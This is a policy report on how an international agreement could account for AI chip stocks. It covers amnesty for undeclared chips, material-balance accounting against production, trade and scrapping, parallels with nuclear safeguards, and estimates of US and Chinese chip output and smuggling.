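Most owners of undeclared chips are not secret government projects, and persuading them to declare their chips may be cheaper than searching for them. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored data center and use them remotely, perhaps with subsidized electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so buying 100,000 of them would cost roughly $3 billion.

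A generous price could also attract more smuggling, since dealers could import chips to sell to the government. The government could address this by paying only for chips made before a fixed date. Sellers might also sell their oldest chips and keep the best ones. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by comparing what each seller hands over with the sales records.

Paying owners to declare smuggled chips won't work if they fear prosecution. An amnesty would let them declare the chips without penalty until a deadline, after which possessing undeclared chips would be an offense. In China's case, the United States would also have to honor the amnesty. It would be forgiving violations of its own export controls, which would be hard to defend at home, but it would learn where the chips were.

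Declarations could also come in stages. Scher and colleagues imagine the United States and China exchanging confidential yearly statements about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers, before any binding limits apply. Each could compare the other's statements with its own intelligence while the stakes were still low. A state that expected a strict agreement later might use the same years to hide chips, so Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to start looking for hidden chips before the agreement takes effect.

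Even an honest government will later find chips it missed. The draft requires parties to register every covered cluster within 120 days, but the schedule in its appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones. Even a diligent government could therefore be in breach on day 121. It would make sense to accept corrections freely during those two years. After that, inspectors could be more lenient about omissions a state reports itself than about ones they discover. Without a deadline like this, a state could do as Syria did and admit to each part of its stock only when someone was about to find it.

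Classified programs are the hardest case for an amnesty. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then declared the uranium, and eighteen months later explained that it had come from weapons. A chip agreement could likewise give states time to close a secret project and move its chips to declared sites without saying what the chips had been used for. That would probably make the inventories more complete. But a state could keep copies of any models it had trained on those chips, whereas South Africa had to melt down its weapons to declare the uranium in them.

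## Balancing the books against production, trade and scrapping

Once inspectors accept a baseline, they can work out how many chips a state should have at any later date and compare that with the number it declares. For one accounting period, such as a year, the calculation is:

Expected closing stock = opening stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips certified destroyed

Unaccounted-for chips = expected closing stock − declared closing stock

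Here is a year's balance for a hypothetical country whose chips each equal one H100.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Made | + 400,000 |
| Imported | + 100,000 |
| Exported | − 150,000 |
| Certified destroyed | − 20,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 1,330,000 |
| Declared closing stock | 1,310,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 20,000 |

Although the gap is only 1.5 percent of the expected stock, it exceeds the 16,000 H100s that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. But every line of the account has some error, so the gap does too. If the gap's standard error is 10,000 chips, an honest country would show a gap of less than 10,000 in either direction about two years in three, and a shortage of 20,000 or more about one year in 44.

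### Where the error comes from

A standard error of 10,000 could arise like this. The individual figures are invented, but each type of error is real.

| Source of error | Standard error, chips |
|---|---|
| Output estimated from the number of wafers | 8,000 |
| Miscounts in the opening and closing stock | 5,000 |
| Shipments on the road at the start or end of the year | 3,000 |
| Mistakes in scrapping records | 1,400 |
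| Combined | 10,000 |

The combined error is less than the sum of the individual errors because independent errors partly cancel out. Inspectors calculate it by squaring each error, adding the squares and taking the square root. If they counted finished chips at the factory instead of estimating output from wafers, the largest error would disappear and the combined error would fall to 6,000. A gap of 20,000 would then be more than three standard errors instead of two, and much harder to attribute to chance.

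Errors that always point the same way add up over time. If inspectors overestimate a factory's output of 400,000 chips a year by 2 percent, 24,000 chips that never existed will seem to be missing after three years. If they underestimate it by 2 percent, the state can hide 8,000 real chips a year and its books will still balance.

Timing can produce even larger gaps. Suppose the factories in the example country, which adds 500,000 chips a year, report each chip on the day it leaves, but data centers report it only once it is running a month later. About 42,000 chips will then be counted in neither place. Installation delays also affect estimates of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which only about 16 million were running if installation takes one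 quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The accounts need a single rule for when a chip enters the stock, and a separate line for chips awaiting installation.

### From wafer to server

Suppose the country's 400,000 new chips resemble H100s, which each have one large processor die and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The factory records might look like this.

| Stage | What the records show |
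|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 dies, or 600,000 in all |
| Wafer test | 420,000 working dies, a yield of 70 percent |
| Memory deliveries | 2.1 million stacks, five for each working die |
| Packaging | 14,000 packaging wafers, each holding 30 chips |
| Final test | 400,000 finished chips, after 20,000 failures |
| Server assembly | 50,000 servers with eight chips each |
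| Installation | The location of each server |

Inspectors can use item accounting from the final test onward. Each chip has its own serial number, which the assembler links to a board and a server and the data center enters in its register. An inspector can pick a serial number from the factory's list and ask to see the chip.

Before that point, the accounts resemble those of a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk. Inspectors can count the wafers, but the number of working dies depends on the yield, which manufacturers keep as a trade secret. If the inspectors' estimate of the yield has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, their estimate of the output has a standard error of about 8,000 finished chips, the largest error in the example.

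The factory knows its yield almost exactly, because it tests every die. A dishonest factory could record good dies as failures and send them elsewhere. To prevent this, inspectors could require it to keep the rejects and destroy them under supervision. The 600,000 places on the wafers would then have to equal the total of 400,000 finished chips, 180,000 dies rejected at the wafer test and 20,000 chips rejected after packaging, so inspectors wouldn't need to estimate the yield. They would still have to sample the rejects, since some might be dummies. They would also have to agree on what counts as a reject, because manufacturers often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest as a working chip.

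The balance also has to include unfinished chips. Epoch AI assumes that a factory uses the processor wafer about 12 weeks before the finished chip is sold, and the memory and packaging about 8 weeks before. At that pace, the country in the example always has about 92,000 chips that have been started but not yet sold, more than four times the gap in its accounts.

### Testing one record against another

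A factory hiding chips would also have to hide the materials and parts used to make them. To make an extra 20,000 chips in secret, the country in the example would need about 500 more processor wafers, 700 more packaging wafers and 105,000 more memory stacks. Inspectors could check all three against suppliers' records.

The memory and packaging records are more useful for this than the wafer records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that manufacturers produce high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging almost entirely for AI. But the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. If the example country's factories had the same mix, the 500 extra wafers would be about half a percent of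 its advanced wafers, and a factory could claim it had used them for phone chips. The extra memory would be 5 percent of what the country's AI chips need, and few other products could account for it.

The records also need to come from different companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the processor wafers and does most of the packaging, so it could make its wafer and packaging records agree by altering both. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, so falsifying the production records would also require a memory maker's help, unless the state had its own memory industry.

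Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking chip production estimates against component supply as one use of its data. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer made, calculates the wafers, packaging and memory they would have needed, and compares the results with estimates of total supply. If the chips would have needed more memory than the world produced, either the chip estimates are too high or the supply estimates are too low. For 2025, Epoch AI puts the chance of such a contradiction at about 5 percent for memory and almost zero for packaging. Passing this test doesn't show that the estimates are right.

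Leftover supply can also be a sign of stockpiling. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory went to buyers other than the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new American export controls. According to Epoch AI, Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December. At five stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.4 million chips.

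Stockpiles weaken the check, because a state that bought memory before an agreement could later make chips without new memory deliveries. The baseline declaration should therefore list memory stacks and unpackaged dies as well as finished chips. Inspectors also need to know which models a factory makes, because the amount of memory per chip varies. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes and its H200 has 141, so the memory for 100,000 B300s could supply more than 200,000 H200s.

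### Production monitoring in the MIRI draft

Article VI of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues covers chip production. The notes to the article on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, suggest monitoring production from the factories that make high-bandwidth memory and processor dies through packaging, testing and server assembly. Monitoring would also cover key equipment, such as ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so that nobody could secretly equip a second supply chain.

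According to the notes, this is feasible because so few plants are involved. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Those plants also make phone chips, but inspectors could tell finished AI chips from them because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. An unpackaged die has no memory attached yet, so inspectors would have to recognize it by its circuits or its size.

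The article lets parties sell chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but not to anyone outside the agreement. Chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales do not. The notes explain that a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider this kind of tracking sufficient for now, because a covert factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build. They add that stealing chips in transit gets easier as the number needed for a violation falls. The factory records would show which chips had disappeared, but not where they went.

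### What trade records miss

Ordinary trade statistics can't supply the import and export figures for the balance. According to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so its net imports should be around 15 percent of world production. Yet it reports importing only $40 billion of chips, or 3 percent of world imports. Most of the rest presumably arrive inside phones, cars and computers, which customs offices record under other headings. AI chips usually cross borders inside servers, so they are easy to miss in the same way. The statistics can also count a chip twice. The United Nations treats Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip shipped to the mainland through Hong Kong is recorded as an export again when it leaves Hong Kong.

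An agreement would need its own shipping records, with the serial number of every chip. Customs data could serve as a check on these records, because the exporting and importing countries each record a shipment. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, though part of the money would have paid for the rest of the servers.

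Smuggling is a plausible explanation. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips is legal within China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to lie to customs than a Malaysian exporter. But such differences can also have innocent explanations. Customs offices often record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by the last destination known when the goods leave. If an exporter knew only that a server made in Malaysia was going to Singapore, Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. If a buyer there then sent the server on to China, China would record an import from Malaysia. With serial numbers, inspectors could tell which explanation was right.

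Searching for individual shipments is slower. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 0.5% of the difference between the Chinese and Malaysian figures.

### Broken, repaired and resold chips

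Chips also leave the stock by wearing out, but nobody can predict precisely how many will. Epoch AI estimates that a typical Nvidia data center chip lasts three to six years. Of the 419 faults that interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run, Meta attributed 148 to the GPUs and 72 to their memory. At that rate, GPU and memory faults would affect about 9 percent of the chips each year. Many such faults disappear after a restart or a repair, so the share that fails permanently must be lower.

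Failure rates are therefore a poor test of a state's scrapping records. At Meta's rate, a country with a million chips would have about 90,000 faults a year. It could plausibly claim to have scrapped 20,000 chips or 60,000. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip counts as part of the stock until inspectors certify its destruction, so a state can't explain a gap by saying that the missing chips wore out.

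The rule will flag some honest owners. If companies in the example country threw away 20,000 dead chips without telling anyone, that would explain the whole gap, but the country couldn't prove it. Certifying dead chips is also technically difficult. They may not be able to report the ID burned into them, as working chips can, and a cheater could put a copied label on an empty package. Inspectors would need to X-ray or cut open a sample before the rest were shredded.

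Repairs create other errors. Suppose a country sends 1,000 faulty boards abroad, each with eight chips, and receives 1,000 replacements. If it records the replacements as imports but doesn't record the faulty boards as exports, its expected stock will be 8,000 chips too high. A repair shop may also move a working chip to a new board. If the register identifies chips by the board's serial number, the chip will seem to have vanished and a new one to have appeared. Using the ID burned into the chip avoids this.

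Resale within a country shouldn't change the national total, but it can take chips off the register. If a cloud company sold 2,500 old servers with eight H100s each to 2,500 small firms, every firm would be under the MIRI draft's cluster limit, and 20,000 chips would legally leave the register while still in the country. The balance needs a line for such sales, or they will cause false alarms when old data centers close.

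Scrapping has mattered little so far because the stock has grown so fast. Epoch AI observes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's computing power even if chips never wore out. Scrapping would matter more under a production cap, and the tighter the cap, the more carefully inspectors would have to check that chips were really destroyed. A country that kept a constant stock of a million chips, each lasting three to six years, would scrap about 170,000 to 330,000 a year and make or import as many replacements. If 10 percent of the scrapping were fake, the country would gain at least 17,000 hidden chips a year, more than enough for the 10^26 FLOP run.

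### Nuclear gaps that lasted for decades

Nuclear plants have had large gaps in their accounts for years without any evidence of theft. In three cases, the unaccounted-for plutonium was enough for many bombs, based on the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

| Case | Period | Gap | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel plant, Tokai, Japan | 1988–1994 | About 70 kg | 9 |
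| Reprocessing plant, Tokai, Japan | 1977–2002 | 206 kg, later 59 kg | 26, later 7 |
| United States, all government plutonium | 1944–1994 | 2,800 kg | 350 |

At the Japanese fuel plant, plutonium dust had settled inside the sealed boxes where machines handled the plutonium. The operator and the IAEA knew the dust was there, but they couldn't measure it precisely enough to rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator eventually stopped production and cleaned out the equipment. By late 1996 it had reduced the amount stuck in the boxes to less than 10 kilograms, reportedly at a cost of about $100 million.

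The gap at the reprocessing plant, which extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, grew by an average of about 8 kilograms a year over a quarter of a century. When Japan disclosed the total in January 2003, it was about 3 percent of the 6,890 kilograms the plant had separated. Three months later, Japanese officials explained 147 kilograms of it. They calculated that 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 12 had stayed in the discarded metal tubes that once held the fuel, and 29 had decayed into another element. That left 59 kilograms unexplained.

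The American figure comes from a 1996 Department of Energy account. The United States had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since 1944. After the department subtracted everything that had been used, lost or given away, its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find. The department's explanations included crude early measurements, overestimates of what reactors had produced, plutonium stuck in pipes and bookkeeping errors. A later account, which ran to 2009, lowered the difference to 2.4 tonnes.

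Chip accounts could develop similar gaps. Chips awaiting installation are like the dust in the boxes, since everyone knows roughly how many there are but nobody has counted them. Overestimating yield is like overestimating what a reactor produced. But finished chips don't decay or stick to the inside of a pipe, so a state has fewer excuses for a lasting gap in them. The Japanese cleanup also shows that an operator willing to pay can sometimes close a gap by stopping work and counting everything. For chips, this might mean shutting a warehouse for a week, which would cost far less.

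### Epoch AI's ledger of the world's chips

The closest thing to a world chip account is Epoch AI's public database, which estimates how many chips each maker has sold and who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its figures of 20.2 million chips worldwide, with 15.7 million traced to particular companies and 1.12 million attributed to China.

Those figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies the same total of 20 million. The distinction matters most for China. Its 1.12 million H100-equivalents include about 1.5 million H20s, each of which counts as 0.15 of an H100. The other chips officially sold there each count as at most one H100, so China's total must exceed 2 million physical chips.

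The ledger starts with chipmakers' revenue. Epoch AI divides it by estimated prices to get the number of chips, then assigns them to buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. These sources don't always agree. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Meta may have changed its plans, but the difference of 116,000 chips, for one well-known company in one year, is seven times the number needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Epoch AI gave Meta a higher share in 2025 than analysts had given it for 2024, because otherwise Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom.

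Epoch AI says the owners it can't identify include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories, so they aren't necessarily hiding. A treaty could require Nvidia and the server makers to open their sales records, which would probably identify most of these owners within weeks.

The ledger's main total for China leaves out smuggled chips, although users can now display an estimate of them separately. Epoch AI made that estimate using two methods. Evidence of chips disappearing from legal channels suggested about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and evidence of sales inside China suggested about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000. The similar results offer little reassurance, because each method has such a wide range, from about 200,000 to around 2 million, that the two were unlikely to disagree.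 Nvidia had also already sold these chips to someone, so the ledger must subtract them from another owner before adding them to China to avoid counting them twice.

Even with perfect sales data, the ledger would not be a full balance. It adds up sales without subtracting broken chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says the ledger leaves out unsold chips in makers' warehouses. It also has no independent count of the closing stock to compare with the total. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's list of data centers, which covered 86 sites and about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power by September 2026, according to *AI data centers*. That is much more than the 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, but more than half of the total still has no known location.

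The ownership figures are also almost a year old, since Epoch AI's published analysis ends with the last quarter of 2025. If the stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it is now nearly 50 million H100-equivalents, and most of the world's AI computing power is too new to be included in the figures.

### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that started in 2023 and runs data centers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the report, the import figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

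| Entry | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 2023 | 0 |
| Imported | At least 136,000 |
| Exported or sold | Unknown |
| Destroyed | Unknown |
| Catalogued | About 86,000 |
| Unaccounted for | At least 50,000, minus the unknown entries |

More than a third of the company's imports were missing from the equipment Nvidia had seen. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 missing GPUs were mostly B200s, with computing power equal to about 111,000 H100s. That much could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 13 days.

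American and Singaporean officials have been examining whether Megaspeed passed chips to China. The company denies breaking any rules, and Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware. The figures alone are not enough to tell, because some of the GPUs may have been in warehouses or at sites Nvidia hadn't visited, or Megaspeed may have legally sold them to another company. The customs records and Nvidia's catalogue may also cover different dates. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of the GPUs.

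A gap this size is far too large to be a counting error, but it took reporters with customs data to find it, two years after the imports began. Under a treaty, Megaspeed would have had to file a transfer record for every GPU that left its data centers. Inspectors could then have compared the serial numbers of the 136,000 imports with those in the racks and asked Megaspeed to account for each missing chip.

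## Comparing what is known of US and Chinese chip production

Reporters could expose the gap in Megaspeed's stock because its chips had crossed borders and left customs records. A chip that Huawei makes in China and sells to a Chinese company leaves no such record abroad. Outsiders can estimate America's chips largely from published accounts, but must infer China's from purchases of parts and machines, taking chips apart, and what executives choose to say. This difference affects how much each country would reveal by declaring its stock, and how well the other could check the declaration.

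### What outsiders can see

American chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories and mostly South Korean memory, so several companies in different countries record the same output, and most of them answer to shareholders. Nvidia reports its revenue to American regulators every quarter and could face prosecution for falsifying it. Taiwan's listed manufacturers publish their revenue every month. The large cloud companies report what they spend on equipment, and developers announce data centers years before opening them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will sell 5.9 million in 2026, equal to about 23 million H100s.

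American records are better at showing how much buyers paid for chips than where the chips went. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports that Singapore accounts for nearly 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, more than China's 13 percent, although Singapore has few end users. Even a buyer in the United States may be foreign-owned. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both companies have Chinese owners.

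Huawei and its main manufacturer, SMIC, disclose little about how many Ascend chips they make, so analysts have had to rely on indirect evidence. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI also looks at toolmakers' financial reports. China's share of sales at Besi, which makes machines for stacking dies, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But the main maker of another kind of stacking machine is private and publishes no figures.

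Chinese documents sometimes reveal banned chip purchases, as in Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026). Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found the chips' "fingerprints" in finished models. This is evidence that a developer used Blackwell chips, but not that the chips were in China, since the developer could have rented them abroad.

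TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) describes Huawei's recent move from years of secrecy to disclosing detailed plans for future chips. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, the company admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company concedes that Nvidia's market share is hard to measure (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Such remarks are weak evidence of output because Huawei may want to appear strong to reassure customers and suggest that American controls have failed, or appear weak to avoid provoking tighter ones.

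### Estimates of Chinese output

Published estimates come from market researchers, chip analysts and unnamed insiders. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites figures from the research firm IDC, and another Decoder article cites figures from SemiAnalysis. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats what Bloomberg's sources said in 2025. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts output for the whole Chinese industry.

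| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Huawei Ascend chips | 805,000 | not given |
| IDC | Huawei AI chips | 812,000 | not given |
| Epoch AI | Huawei Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Bloomberg's sources | Ascend 910C only | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| DIGITIMES | High-end chips from all Chinese vendors | about 900,000 | 2.12 million |
| IDC | Cards from all Chinese vendors | 1.65 million | not given |

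The table's 2025 figure for DIGITIMES is inferred from its forecast that output will grow 136 percent in 2026. That figure is little more than half of IDC's, probably because DIGITIMES leaves out weaker chips. IDC attributes 265,000 cards to Alibaba's chip unit and 116,000 each to Baidu's chip unit and Cambricon, and some of these cards may not be "high-end".

The first three estimates for Huawei in 2025 agree to within 2 percent, but they are not fully independent. Epoch AI, for example, takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. The estimates also do not establish how many of each chip Huawei made. The older 910B has about half the performance of the 910C. If 300,000 of the 800,000 chips were 910Cs and the rest 910Bs, the total would be about 420,000 H100-equivalents. If 600,000 were 910Cs, it would be about 530,000. The difference is about seven times the 16,000 H100s needed for a 90-day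 run of 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei can make in 2026 with its memory supply. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million memory stacks before the US memory controls. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them and that one chip in five fails during packaging. At that failure rate, Huawei uses five stacks for each working 910B and ten for each working 910C.

| Memory for Ascend chips | Stacks, millions |
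|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | − 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | − 6.1 |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. But if Huawei got 70 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, or if the packaging yield was 70 percent, they would be enough for only about 150,000. Epoch AI raises its estimate to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory supplied part of the 2025 production, which would have left more of the stockpile unused. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls this estimate highly speculative.

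The rest of the 1.5 million are newer Ascend 950s. About 750,000 would use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 would use smuggled memory. Epoch AI counts the 1.5 million chips as 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. At the extremes of its confidence intervals, the share is only 6 percent.

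The supply of processor wafers does not set a useful upper limit on these figures. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Ascend production needs at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month, less than half its advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Each 910C contains two dies, and a wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size. At a 30 percent yield, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 2.9 million chips a year. A 50 percent yield would raise that to 4.8 million. The actual yield is secret, though Tom's Hardware says it is substantially lower than TSMC's.

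Stockpiled dies and slow production also make it hard to match factory activity to a year's output. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC by evading export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, so it could ship many chips while SMIC was making few. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC, so a wafer that SMIC starts in June would not become a chip until the following year.

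Most of the best evidence about Huawei concerns foreign parts. TSMC's dies, Samsung's memory and the distributors' revenue all left traces outside China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, and two-thirds of the chips Epoch forecasts for that year could already contain Chinese memory. As Huawei replaces foreign suppliers with Chinese ones, outsiders will lose these sources. They may gain a few others, such as disclosures from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. According to SemiAnalysis, CXMT has been preparing to list its shares, and listed companies have to tell investors about their production. But these disclosures would be a poor substitute for records held by a company outside Beijing's control.

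### How many chips smugglers have moved

China's stock also includes smuggled chips. In the most detailed study so far, published in April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be roughly a third of China's computing power, and the top of the interval would be more than half.

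The study's first method counts chips that left legal channels. Epoch AI compiled cases from indictments and news reports that add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000) and the missing Megaspeed GPUs (111,000) account for almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

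The other method starts with dealers inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or about 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thinks 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers reporters could find, so the full total would be nearly 150,000. For 2025, Epoch AI used wider ranges and allowed for higher sales during that spring's ban on the H20. The median estimate for the two years combined was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

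Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion method. It acknowledges that this narrows the interval. Averaging is most justified when the two methods' errors are independent, but both methods rely on the same kind of journalism, and several cases appear in both sets of evidence. The published interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

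The detection rate is the main uncertainty in the estimate of chip diversion. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have noticed about 25 percent of diverted chips, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. It chose the figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. With the other assumptions unchanged, a rate of 10 percent would raise the estimate from 530,000 to about 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 percent would lower it to about 170,000.

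Two earlier estimates were lower. One, from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), covered only 2024. The other, by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, extended the CNAS figure through 2025. The table gives the medians and 90 percent intervals that Epoch AI reports.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
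| Chips, 2025 | not covered | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | not covered | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | not covered | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's median is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips. The gap widens to 47 percent in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the powerful B200s. The three estimates support one another less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its number of dealers for 2024 and much of its sales range from CNAS.

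News since April could lower or raise estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. Without Megaspeed, the cases in Epoch AI's database would total only 171,000 H100-equivalents. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Grunewald also cites a press report of shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, some of which may be the same chips. He estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

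### What each country would reveal

Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding its interval for smuggled chips gives a total between 1.4 million and 2.7 million. If China had 2.4 million and declared 1.5 million, both figures would fall within that range, and outsiders could not tell which was right. The 900,000 undeclared H100-equivalents would be enough for 56 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting 90 days.

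The American range is narrower as a percentage, but not necessarily in number of chips. If American companies owned 15 million H100-equivalents and outsiders could estimate that total to within 5 percent, the estimate could be off by 750,000 in either direction. Published accounts are therefore not precise enough for either country. However, an inspectorate could narrow the American error faster by examining existing sales records held outside the government.

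The United States would therefore give up less than China by declaring its chip stock. Its declaration would mainly add exact numbers to what companies have already announced. China would reveal facts that US sanctions officials are looking for, such as which factories make Ascend chips, which machines they use, and who supplies the memory. Any foreign supplier named in the declaration could become the next target of US controls.

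After reports about Megaspeed in November 2026, the Commerce Department put it and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts sales to them (Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*). A Chinese official who declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would expect the department to list the dealers too, and the chips would count toward China's cap. Hiding the chips would avoid both consequences. American export controls therefore give China a reason to file an incomplete declaration, even if it intends to obey every limit on training.

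China's incentives would depend on the kind of cap. Under an equal ceiling for both countries, it would gain by understating its stock. Under a freeze at existing levels, it could gain by overstating domestic production and then building up to the declared figure. Outside estimates of Huawei's output are too uncertain to reveal a moderate lie in either direction.

Published work offers little help with this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their review does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

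### Whether Washington could hide chips too

China could reply that the United States is less open than it appears. An American intelligence agency could buy chips through a contractor and run them at a classified site, or keep them at a base in an allied country that agreed not to report them.

This objection is right for small numbers of chips. Sixteen thousand H100s equal 0.07 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026, too little for a reader of Nvidia's accounts to notice. The same quantity is 1.8 percent of Huawei's expected output, and nobody outside China could measure that output precisely enough to notice it either. Neither country's production is therefore known well enough to reveal a secret stock just large enough for one forbidden run.

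Hiding hundreds of thousands of chips would be harder for Washington than for Beijing. The 900,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $28 billion at the price of an H100. TSMC would have records of making them, the memory companies would have records of supplying parts, and Nvidia would have records of selling them. Inspectors with access to all three sets of records could see that someone had bought chips missing from the American declaration, even if the chips had since been sent to an ally. In China, by contrast, one government has power over the designer, the factory, the memory maker and the buyer.

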